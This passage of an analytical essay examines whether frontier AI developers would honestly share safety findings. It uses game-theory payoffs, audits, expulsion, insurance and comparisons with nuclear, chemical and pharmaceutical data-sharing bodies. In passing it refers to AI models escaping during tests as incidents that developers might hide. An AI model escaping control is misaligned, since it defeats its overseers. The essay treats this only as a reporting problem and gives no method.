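In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. Their sources included free lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organisations shared information. Among the feeds listing computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, one contained 361,004 addresses and another only 1,572. The larger feed may still be less useful. Li and colleagues point out that the address of a computer looking for decades-old weaknesses is worth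 less than that of one targeting the recipient's industry with a new method.

They also found that most indicators appeared in only one feed. They got much the same results when they repeated the analysis for a period two years away from the first.

Expensive feeds overlap very little too. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) examined 420,173 indicators that two leading commercial vendors had supplied from 2013 to 2018. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors did have an indicator, the second got it about a month after the first on average. To avoid understating the overlap, Bouwman and colleagues treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, where some earlier researchers had used 30.

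When only one member reports an indicator, the club can't tell from that alone whether the member made a rare discovery or a mistake, and a rule that rewards novelty rewards both. Delays are also ambiguous. A vendor that shares an indicator a month after a competitor may have found it a month later, so a club that wants to penalise lateness needs to know when each member found it.

Coverage, the share of relevant attacks that a feed contains, is the hardest of these qualities to measure, because nobody has a full list of attacks to compare the feed with. A safety exchange would face the same difficulty, because the other members couldn't tell what share of its findings a member had contributed without knowing about the ones it withheld.

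These studies mostly concern products for sale, so they don't measure free-riding. Still, a points system for AI safety findings would probably be harder to run than one for indicators. The CTA can automatically check whether it has seen an internet address before, but a person has to read two accounts of an agent's escape to tell whether they describe the same fault.

### When nobody can verify a report

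*Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* (Ziv, 1993) shows why a member might send information that is false as well as incomplete. In many earlier models, firms could hide what they knew but couldn't lie about it. Ziv let firms lie and found that they always would.

*Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) describes another researcher's model, in which two firms tell each other their production costs and then decide how much to produce. Nobody can check what they say. If each believed the other, both would claim the lowest possible cost, because a firm that expects a low-cost rival to produce a lot will produce less itself. Each firm knows this, so neither has reason to believe the other.

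Ziv's solution is to make a firm that claims a low cost give up a sum of money. If the sum is large enough, only a firm that really has a low cost will find the claim worthwhile. Firms can reduce the expense by paying each other instead of throwing the money away, but in some cases the expense still exceeds the benefit of sharing.

Goltsman and Pavlov found that a neutral mediator can sometimes make honesty more profitable than lying without these payments. In their example, two firms each have a unit cost of 0 or 2, and the price is 3 minus their total output. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of the low cost, and a low-cost firm always produces its maximum of 0.9 units. If the firms talk directly, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.024 from telling the truth and 0.047 from lying. Lying is more profitable because it persuades a high-cost rival to cut its output from 0.33 to 0.05.

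Now suppose the firms report to the mediator in private, and the mediator makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A lie still makes a high-cost rival produce less. But the liar no longer learns its rival's cost, so it can't adjust its own output in response. Its expected profit falls to 0.018, less than it would get by telling the truth. With these figures, honesty pays only if the chance of a low cost is at least about 63 per cent.

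A data steward could use the same idea against stripped reports. The steward would show the causes of other members' escapes only to members that explained the causes of their own, and would tell the rest only that the escapes had happened. This would penalize stripping without requiring the steward to verify anything. But a member could invent a cause, and any member that lost access to the causes would be more likely to have an accident.

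The motive to lie is also different in a safety exchange than in Ziv's model, where firms want their rivals to produce less. A developer might similarly exaggerate a danger to make a rival delay a model, but one that just wants other members' findings while giving little can leave things out. Omissions are probably more common than false reports, since a false report can embarrass its author if someone later tests it.

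### Checks and ways around them

A set format is the simplest check on reports stripped of useful detail. Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government's exchange, requires submissions in a standard structure and lets submitters see whether theirs passed validation, according to CISA guidance. An AI exchange could require the cause of an incident, the date of discovery, the systems affected and an explanation of anything left out. A member could get around this by writing "configuration error" under the cause, since an unhelpful answer is harder for software to detect than an empty field.

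A club can address late reports by setting deadlines that run from discovery. It might require a short warning within three days and a full account within 30, which would leave time for an honest investigation. Members could respond by waiting to classify an event as a finding, so the deadlines should run from the first internal record of the problem, such as an engineer's message, rather than from a manager's decision that it counts. But staff might then avoid writing things down, and the deadlines would have no effect on a developer that never searches its test records.

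Ratings by recipients would help most against trivial reports. Each recipient could say whether it changed anything because of a report, which is harder to fake than a high score for usefulness. But with only six members, two could agree to praise each other's reports, or one could mark down a close competitor. Recipients may also value convenience too highly. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about how many threats a feed missed. A member that sent tidy, easy reports and withheld the difficult ones might therefore get good ratings.

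In Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA scores indicators by how far other sources confirm them or are consistent with them. This can help catch mistakes, but the low overlap between feeds suggests that many genuine discoveries would have no confirmation. A member could also earn good scores by repeating what everyone already knew.

A random audit can look for what a member left out, but its chance of success depends heavily on which records the auditor samples. If Anthropic had hidden the three incidents in its 141,006 test runs, an auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any. If a developer kept a log of 60 suspected incidents and withheld three serious ones in that log from the club, an auditor who read ten entries at random would have a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. The developer could defeat this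 audit by recording serious incidents somewhere else, so the auditor would also need to search raw test records for signs of escape.

The club can also compare a member's reports with what later becomes public through journalists, courts or the member's own publications. When Google confirmed its Gemini incidents in September 2026, for example, the Forum could have checked whether and when Google had told the other members. This check takes little effort, but it works only for events that become public, and often only after the information is no longer useful. It may also discourage members from publishing, because a developer that publishes more gives the club more chances to find omissions.

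Embedded outside evaluators could see much more than the other members can. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As of early October, no one seems to have publicly announced that evaluators have begun work under these pledges or which records they will see. The pledges come from two of the Forum's six members and weren't meant as a check on what members share with each other.

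If their contracts allowed it, evaluators could compare a developer's incident log with what the developer had sent to the exchange. They could then confirm a report of no incidents without showing the log to competitors. They could also judge whether a redaction protected a victim or removed useful information.

A developer could get around evaluators in several ways. It could choose friendly ones, give them access to some teams but not others, or discuss awkward incidents only with its lawyers. It could also forbid them to tell the exchange anything. They might then know that a report was late or stripped of detail while the other members kept trusting it. To rely on evaluators, an exchange would therefore need a say in who they were, what they could see and what they could tell the other members.

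## Can a small club punish or expel a member that holds back?

A firm that withheld its finding in the six-firm game came out ahead partly because the game lasted only one year. If the exchange runs for many years, the other members can expel the firm once they discover the withholding, and it then misses every later year's findings. Whether the threat of expulsion deters the firm depends on how soon the others would find out and how much the firm cares about later years.

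### When the threat of expulsion works

Suppose the six firms play the game every year and permanently expel any firm they catch withholding. An honest member gets 21.5 a year. A withholder gets 25 a year until the others expel it. After that it gets 10 a year, because it still benefits when the remaining five avoid accidents.

How much a firm cares about the future is its discount factor, δ, the value today of receiving 1 a year from now. Honest membership is worth 21.5/(1 − δ) today. If the others discover the withholding after one year, withholding is worth 25 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

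δ ≥ (25 − 21.5)/(25 − 10) ≈ 0.23.

Almost any firm would meet this condition. But if discovery takes four years, the withholder collects 25 four times, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.23, or δ of at least about 0.70. An AI developer could easily fall short of that. If it thinks the exchange has a one-in-three chance of collapsing each year, its discount factor can't be above 0.67.

The club may also have only a chance p of catching a withholder each year, in which case a member does better by sharing when δ is at least 3.5/(3.5 + 11.5p). A random audit of Anthropic's raw test runs has a 2 per cent chance of success, so δ would have to be at least about 0.94. The audit of a log of suspected incidents has a 43 per cent chance, so δ would have to be only 0.41. Better audits therefore help a club more than harsher penalties, at least when the harshest penalty is already expulsion.

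These figures assume that every finding costs 6 to share. Suppose that one year a developer has an unusually damaging finding that would cost 40 to share. Withholding it saves the developer 37.5, but if the others find out straight away, the developer loses 11.5 in each later year. It will share only if δ is at least 0.77. The threat of expulsion is weakest for the findings a developer most wants to hide, which may also be the ones its rivals most need.

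Repetition makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the others to withhold no matter what it does, withholding is still its best choice every year.

### What expulsion costs the other members

Each of the five honest members gets 16.5 a year with one withholder in the club, but only 14 if they expel it. They lose no findings by expelling it, but the withholder has more accidents without their findings, and those accidents hurt the honest members too.

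A safety exchange is harder to police than many other clubs because expelling a developer leaves its competitors in more danger. By contrast, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) mentions New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys from the traps of people who overfish. That punishment leaves more lobsters for everyone else.

A withholder may therefore doubt that the others will expel it, or expect them to take it back if they do. Once it is outside, all six firms would gain if it returned and shared honestly, since each would get 21.5. A punishment that hurts everyone gives everyone a reason to cancel it, which economists call the problem of renegotiation. If the club readmitted the firm immediately, the firm would get 25 in one year and 21.5 in every other year, so it would have lost nothing by withholding.

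Tolerating the withholder could leave the other five members even worse off than expelling it. Each of them could get 20 rather than 16.5 by withholding too, and has little reason not to after seeing that nobody objects. If all six withhold, each gets 0. Members who expect this will compare the 14 they would get after an expulsion with 0 instead of 16.5, which makes the threat of expulsion believable again.

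But the club can't do this many times. The table assumes that the club discovers withholding after a year and that sharing a finding costs 6 no matter how many members receive it.

| Members | Honest member gets | Withholder gets | Expelled firm gets | Lowest δ at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 12 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.83 |

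Each expulsion makes membership less valuable, which makes it harder to deter the next member from withholding data. With only two members left, the drawbacks of sharing would outweigh the benefits.

### Smaller penalties first

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the successful ones tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and increase when offences are more serious or repeated. A light first penalty suits a member that made an honest mistake, and it shows the others that breaches are noticed.

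A temporary suspension would be one step on such a scale. If the club suspended a withholder for one year, the withholder would gain 3.5 in the year it held back and lose 11.5 in the year it was suspended. That deters any firm with a δ of at least 0.30, not much higher than the 0.23 for permanent expulsion. The others would still be tempted to end the suspension early, because each loses 7.5 during the suspension compared with having an honest sixth member.

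They would have no such temptation if the penalty benefited them. Suppose the withholder stayed in the club, shared honestly from then on, and owed each of the other five engineering work that lowered its own payoff by 2 and raised the recipient's by 2. Each of the five would get 23.5 that year, more than the 21.5 it would get by forgiving the debt. The withholder would lose 10 after gaining 3.5, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least 0.35. It would also keep receiving warnings. The club would still need a harsher penalty for a member that refused to do the work.

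The club could also take away benefits that save money but don't prevent accidents. A member that holds back could lose its committee seats, or access to shared test datasets that it could build itself, but would still hear about exploitable flaws.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry has relied on penalties short of expulsion. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, the utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread lessons from accidents and near misses. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the utilities.

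INPO's inspectors regularly visit each plant and rate it. The ratings aren't public, but the utilities' chief executives hear them together at an annual meeting. This embarrasses the head of a badly run utility without cutting its plants off from anyone's safety lessons, and the other members lose almost nothing by it.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The members of a mutual pay for each other's losses, so each has a financial reason to want the others' plants well run.

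The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to close. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, these pressures combined slowly. In 1985 its owner, Philadelphia Electric, drew up an improvement programme after criticism from both INPO and the NRC. By mid-1986 both bodies had found new problems, and some old ones remained. The company drew up a second, more comprehensive plan. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

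Replacement electricity was soon costing the company an extra $5 million a month, according to a newspaper report cited in a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. In October the regulator put off reviewing the company's reorganisation plan because the plan didn't address weaknesses in corporate management. INPO also sharply criticised top management early in 1988, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

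INPO had therefore identified trouble at Peach Bottom about two years before the shutdown, but its private pressure wasn't enough to fix it. The regulator imposed the expensive punishment. INPO's criticism probably had more influence in 1988, when the company needed to convince the regulator that it could run the plant safely.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of US utilities stayed outside both systems for comparison. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, point to conditions that made INPO's job easier: the industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and no US agency licenses their models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

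### Responsible Care without sanctions

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker penalties. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes containing over 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled a member for this.

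King and Lenox tested the programme using public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. The number of participating firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in yearly improvement was small, at 0.045 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

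They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about 2. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it, or because members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and reached a harsher conclusion. Using statistical methods meant to account for the kinds of firm that chose to join, they found that plants owned by participating firms emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

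The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. When they matched participating plants with similar ones outside, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

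A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion does great harm to the plant's owner, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A firm that learns how to prevent explosions has its own reason to use the lesson. If so, a club without sanctions may be good at getting members to use what they receive, even if it can't get them to do things that only benefit others, such as cutting emissions or sharing an embarrassing finding.

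The association later tightened the programme. From 2005, members had to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and renew the certificate every three years. Two studies of the period from 1996 to 2010 found no clear benefit:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions in a sample of 821 plants.
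- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

An earlier draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), reported a preliminary result in favour of certification, that emissions from members' plants fell compared with those from other plants. The 2019 version did not confirm this result.

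The draft's description of the programme suggests two reasons why certification may have added little. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting and meeting goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so certification may have had less left to improve. An AI exchange would risk a similar result if it certified that each member had a procedure for reporting incidents without checking which incidents members reported.

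The American Forest & Paper Association expelled 15 companies when it made its sustainable forestry programme a condition of membership in 1996, and another ten resigned, citing the programme. An association that can lose 25 companies and carry on is in a much stronger position to expel members than a club of six.

Lenox, drawing on his studies with King and with Jennifer Nash, argues that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to attract poor performers and let members slack off after joining. But he explains that penalties are usually weak, because members can avoid them by leaving and antitrust law limits fines and collective boycotts. King and Lenox suggest that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the members but know enough to judge them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds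 that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

The evidence on Responsible Care concerns how firms ran their plants, so it applies only indirectly to sharing information. That evidence exists only because the law made chemical firms publish their emissions. Nobody could run a similar study of the Frontier Model Forum, because no public record shows what its members found and didn't share.

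### Which penalties could AI developers use?

Apart from expulsion, a club of AI developers could use several kinds of pressure, some of which depend on outsiders.

| Penalty | What the withholder loses | What it costs the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | The others' findings | More danger from an unsafe rival |
| Criticism before other chief executives | Standing among its peers | Very little |
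| Publicity | Trust among customers and the public | The public may blame the whole industry |
| Higher insurance premiums | Money | Very little, and a mutual's members may gain |
| Customers' contracts | Sales | Possible legal trouble if it looks like a boycott |
| Referral to a regulator | Time, money and perhaps permission to operate | The regulator may investigate them too |

Criticism in front of other chief executives would be the easiest punishment to start. At a yearly meeting, the Forum could read out what each member searched, what it reported and how long it took. With only six members, a weak record would be obvious. But the Forum would at present have to rely on what members told it, whereas INPO's ratings come from its own inspectors. A chief executive who thinks sharing harms the company may also not be embarrassed at having shared little.

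Public exposure is riskier. If the Forum announced that one developer had hidden an escape by its model, newspapers would probably report it as an AI scandal rather than a success for self-regulation. The other members would share the damage, so they might prefer to say nothing.

Customers such as banks or government departments could, without the club's help, require a developer to belong to an exchange and report incidents to it within a set time as a condition of buying access to its model. They have a reason to care whether the developer complies, since a fault at the developer could affect them too. They would still need someone to tell them whether it was complying, and a certificate of good standing from the Forum would be weak evidence if the Forum had never refused one.

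Referral to a regulator was the strongest form of pressure in the nuclear industry, and it would be the hardest for AI developers to copy. INPO could hand its assessment to an agency with inspectors and the power to close a plant. If the Forum passed on a similar assessment, the authorities might investigate, but they have no routine power to stop a developer from running a model. Members might also share less with the Forum if they thought it would pass their admissions to the government.

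### Insurance as a penalty

An insurer can penalise a firm that withholds data without cutting it off from warnings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make frontier AI safer in this way. Insurance can make accidents more likely because firms have less reason to prevent losses they won't pay for, which is called moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting firms, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them, or rejecting claims from firms that broke the policy's terms. Insurance makes an industry safer overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

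Trout concludes that frontier AI has the potential for such a benefit, mainly for catastrophic risks. His reasons include spillovers from safety research and the damage that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would do to every developer. He recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. This resembles the nuclear utilities' arrangement.

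A mutual would strengthen the incentive to share in the six-firm game. Each finding that a firm receives saves that firm 3 and every other firm 0.5. If a mutual covered the full 3 and divided the cost equally, each of the six firms would bear 0.5 of it. Passing on a finding would then save the giver 1 for each rival that received it, or 5 in total. Sharing would still cost 6, leaving the giver 1 worse off, compared with 3.5 before.

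The recipient would have less reason to act on the finding, though, because it would keep only 0.5 of the 3 it saved directly, and the other members would get the remaining 2.5. The mutual would have to check that members fixed the faults they heard about, or cover only part of each loss.

A mutual could also impose a surcharge on a member that withheld a finding. The money would lower the other members' premiums, so they would have no reason to waive the charge, as with the engineering debt. If the policy required members to share known faults, the insurer could refuse to pay for an accident caused by a fault the member had hidden. That would make it much riskier to falsely report no incidents, because investigators search a firm's records after a serious accident. It would do less to deter a firm that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway, and it could leave victims without compensation.

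Insurers don't always behave like good regulators. Trout acknowledges that critics of the idea have found insurers that set premiums too low to win business, and others that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. An AI insurer would also struggle to set a premium because it would have few or no past catastrophes to learn from. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the subject, although the company didn't fund the research.

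Trout doesn't expect developers to set up a mutual unless the government requires them to insure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for large losses themselves, so the threat of losing cover would mean little to them at present. His proposed mandate would therefore bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover itself.

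## How do pharmaceutical companies pool toxicity data without giving away their drugs?

Drug companies' data exchanges have relied mainly on letting members hide the part of a finding they most want to protect, rather than on punishing members that hold back. Since 2010, groups of companies have pooled animal test results, often without telling each other which compounds they tested.

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it tests it on animals such as rats and dogs. Several groups of animals get different doses, and a control group gets none. Researchers monitor the animals' health and blood, then examine their organs after death. These preclinical toxicity data show which organs the drug may harm and help the company choose a safe first dose for people.

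Companies rarely publish results for compounds that fail. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) explains that a company may still be working on related compounds, and that journals may not want routine toxicology reports. Rivals can therefore repeat each other's failures without knowing it. Regulators see more of this data than any one company does, as the industry non-profit TransCelerate notes in describing its *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 10,000 study datasets in its standard electronic format, according to *sendigR* (2024), but companies can't browse their rivals' submissions.

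Rivals' results are especially useful for working out why a compound is toxic. A drug acts on a target, usually a protein in the body. If the drug damages the liver, the cause may be its action on the target, in which case other drugs with the same target may do the same damage. Or the cause may be the compound's chemical structure, in which case a different compound might be safe. A company that has tested only one compound often can't tell which, but a rival's results for another compound with the same target can help.

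The structure is also the main secret, because a rival that knows it can make the compound or a close relative. Companies protect the target and the disease they hope to treat as well, and sometimes rare toxic effects that could reveal how a drug works.

### eTOX and its steward

From 2010 to 2016, the eTOX project brought together 13 drug companies, including Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, with universities and small technology firms. Its €18.7 million in funding came through the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry.

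The data steward was Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit. Lhasa had already run shared databases on impurities that might cause mutations and on excipients, the inactive ingredients in medicines, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (2012). Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe how an old study entered the pool:

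1. The company cleared the report internally and decided how much of it to share.
2. The company or a contractor copied the results into a standard form, and the company checked them.
3. The company sent Lhasa the confidential and non-confidential information in separate files.
4. Lhasa checked the entries and kept the confidential ones in a separate database. Curators then matched each company's wording to a common vocabulary.

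Each company sorted its data into four categories:

| Category | What other members could see |
|---|---|
| Public | Structure and results, which outsiders could also request |
| Non-confidential | Structure and results |
| Confidential | Results, but not the structure or how the drug works |
| Private | Nothing, though the owner could use the data to test the project's models |

Lhasa held the hidden information about confidential compounds. Researchers building the project's prediction models could use it if they signed a secrecy agreement with the owner.

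A search can also give away a secret, since a company that looks up a structure is probably working on something similar. eTOX therefore let companies install the whole system on their own networks, where nobody else could see their searches.

The pool grew slowly at first. By the end of 2012, only half the companies had contributed any reports, and the database covered 160 substances. By August 2014 it covered 1,403, of which 37 per cent were confidential. The final total was 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021).

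Companies had to report their progress every month, but eTOX had no give-to-get rule like those of the credit bureaus. All members could see the shared data, and each decided what to keep confidential. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) acknowledges that some companies contributed too little. It recommends that future projects set a target from the start for how much data members should share openly with each other.

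### What the pooled studies showed

Briggs and colleagues describe how a company used the pool to investigate two possible drugs. Both had affected rats' blood, for example by reducing the number of red blood cells. Both also contained a benzoic acid group, and the company's chemists wondered whether removing it would solve the problem. In the pool, 18 per cent of compounds with this group had affected the blood, compared with 26 per cent of all compounds, so the group didn't seem to be the cause.

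A second search found two similar compounds that had a related target but lacked the benzoic acid group. They had caused the same main effects in rats, and the effects also appeared in dogs. This suggested that the target was responsible.

The company learned this without new animal tests, but it isn't clear whether it would otherwise have run any. The first comparison is also weak because only about 13 compounds, or 1.1 per cent, contained the group. About two of those (18 per cent) affected the blood, compared with the three or four expected at the average rate. Briggs and colleagues belonged to the project, so they had reason to choose a favourable example.

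The pool also produced results that didn't require knowing the compounds' structures. ALT, the blood marker that best predicted changes in liver tissue, detected only 40 per cent of the compounds that caused them. Counting a change in either ALT or alkaline phosphatase, another marker, raised this to 48 per cent with slightly fewer false alarms. A company with only its own share of the pool, about 90 compounds, could have estimated these rates only roughly.

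### eTRANSAFE and partial sharing

eTRANSAFE, the successor to eTOX, also had IMI funding and ran for nearly six years, until February 2023. Lhasa again looked after the animal data. Companies supplied studies faster than before, but by the project's midpoint they had classified 91 per cent of these as data that other members couldn't see. Pognan and colleagues identify legal barriers as the biggest problem.

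The project therefore explored partial sharing. Members would see all the results of a study but not the compound's structure, name or target, the disease it was meant to treat, or the company that made it. They could still compare how often an effect appeared in different species. If a member found a rare effect that mattered to its own drug, it could ask the owner for more details in confidence. Owners could reveal more as a compound aged and became less sensitive, so it made sense to collect the data early, even if nobody else could see them yet.

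Data on control animals were the easiest to share because those animals had received no drug. Five companies began pooling data on control rats from four-week studies to create "virtual control groups" that could replace some of the live animals in future tests.

The project's final report, published by the EU as *Enhancing TRANslational SAFEty Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*, claims that this could help replace up to 25 per cent of the animals used in toxicity studies, which is the entire control group in a study with four equal groups. But the figure is a projection, and in 2021 Pognan and colleagues expected that companies would have to run real control groups alongside virtual ones for years before regulators accepted the method.

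By the end of the project, eTRANSAFE had gathered more than 10,000 studies from 13 companies, according to Medical Xpress (2023). That total may include the 6,500 studies it took over from eTOX.

Masking chemical structures makes data harder to check. *Local QSAR based on quantum chemistry calculations* (2024) describes a separate collection of results from the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Contributors included fifteen pharmaceutical and chemical companies. Many of the structures were hidden, so the researchers had to look for duplicates by comparing molecular weights and other properties.

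The masked data were still valuable. They covered 757 unpublished compounds, of which 29 per cent tested positive. Public databases had only 420 compounds of the same type, and 59 per cent tested positive, so anyone relying on public data alone could have greatly overestimated the risk. *Bacterial mutagenicity test data* (2021) reports that when eight Japanese companies published their Ames results openly, they covered only 99 chemicals. The two efforts covered different kinds of chemicals, but the difference in size suggests that companies share more when they can hide structures.

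### What survived when the funding ended

eTOX left its business plan until late in the project. It then planned to sell access from 2017, with fees that depended partly on a customer's size and on whether it contributed new data. The 6,500 studies passed on to eTRANSAFE gave much of the database a second life.

eTRANSAFE's platform, ToxHub, went to a software company, which announced in Instem (2023) that it had exclusive rights to take it over. Instem was still selling the product in September 2026 under the name Centrus, with access to toxicology data from leading drug companies. It describes itself as a "trusted data steward". One of the project's universities also keeps an archive for former members, according to eTRANSAFE. The existing data have therefore outlived the public funding, but it is less clear how much new data companies have added since.

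### DataCelerate, a pool without public funding

BioCelerate, a subsidiary of TransCelerate, started in 2016 with six members: Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Shionogi. They paid for it themselves, without public funding, though BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* notes that they didn't disclose the fees. BioCelerate had seven members by 2021.

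The DataCelerate platform went live in 2018. Companies can use it to upload, search and download studies with identifying details removed (Ross, 2018, *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development*). Only member companies have access. In 2019, BioCelerate planned to let members share chemical structures if they wished.

At that point, the database covered only eight identified targets, and only two had data on more than one compound. Members could therefore separate the effects of a target from those of a compound's structure in very few cases. In 2021, BioCelerate was still working to add data and increase use of the platform.

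TransCelerate (2021), whose author worked for Bristol-Myers Squibb, describes two modest successes. Shionogi found two studies of compounds that acted on an enzyme it was interested in, and combined them with two of its own. All four showed damage to the adrenal glands, which suggested that acting on the enzyme was the cause. Bristol-Myers Squibb compared its results with another company's and became more confident that patients might tolerate its compound. Neither account describes a company cancelling a study or dropping a drug because of the data.

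Both companies needed to know the target, which eTRANSAFE's partial sharing would have hidden. But revealing targets may help competitors. When Applied Clinical Trials asked Mike Graziano, who led the initiative, about companies developing similar drugs, he said sharing was in some respects "increasing the competition". Companies would still compete to develop the best compound, but they would know more about whether the target was worth pursuing.

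TransCelerate still listed DataCelerate as an initiative in May 2026. DataCelerate started small, which suggests that public funding may have helped eTOX attract more companies, though the two projects differed in other ways.

### MELLODDY and joint training

MELLODDY avoided a shared database altogether. Ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a model together to predict what a compound will do in laboratory tests. They used federated learning, in which each company's data stay on its own computers:

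1. Each company converts its compounds' structures into a standard numerical form.
2. It trains a copy of the shared model on its own compounds and test results.
3. It sends out only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.
4. The system combines the changes from all the companies, and each continues training from the updated model.

The changes could reveal something about a company's data, so they need protection too. One method is to add random numbers that sum to zero. Suppose three companies want to change a parameter by 2, 5 and −1. They add 10, −4 and −6, and send 12, 1 and −7. The total is still 6, but nobody can work out a company's change from the number it sent.

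Companies can't freely compare their compound collections. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) explains that showing which of one company's compounds resemble another's would reveal too much.

The scale was much larger than in the animal-data pools. The model was trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). All ten companies got modestly better predictions than from models trained only on their own data. The joint model closed 4 per cent of the gap between those models' scores and a perfect score in predicting whether a compound was active, and 2 per cent in predicting how active it was. A model that scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first task would improve to 0.712.

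The larger benefit was that the models could handle more compounds. A measure of how often their predictions were sufficiently certain rose by a median of 12 per cent.

There is better evidence of benefit for MELLODDY than for the other pools because each company could compare results with and without the others' data. But MELLODDY's members got only a better model, whereas a toxicologist using eTOX can open a study and see what happened to the animals. Members would also find it hard to notice if one company had left out its best data.

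MELLODDY was a fixed-term project that ended in 2022, but companies still use its method, federated learning. Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives other companies access to some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train the models on their data, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) reports. Five companies are also piloting federated learning for antibodies and similar drugs.

Even with these tools, drug companies still hold a lot back. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) says they are often unwilling to share their compound collections, even compounds that have failed.

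### What would carry over to AI safety findings

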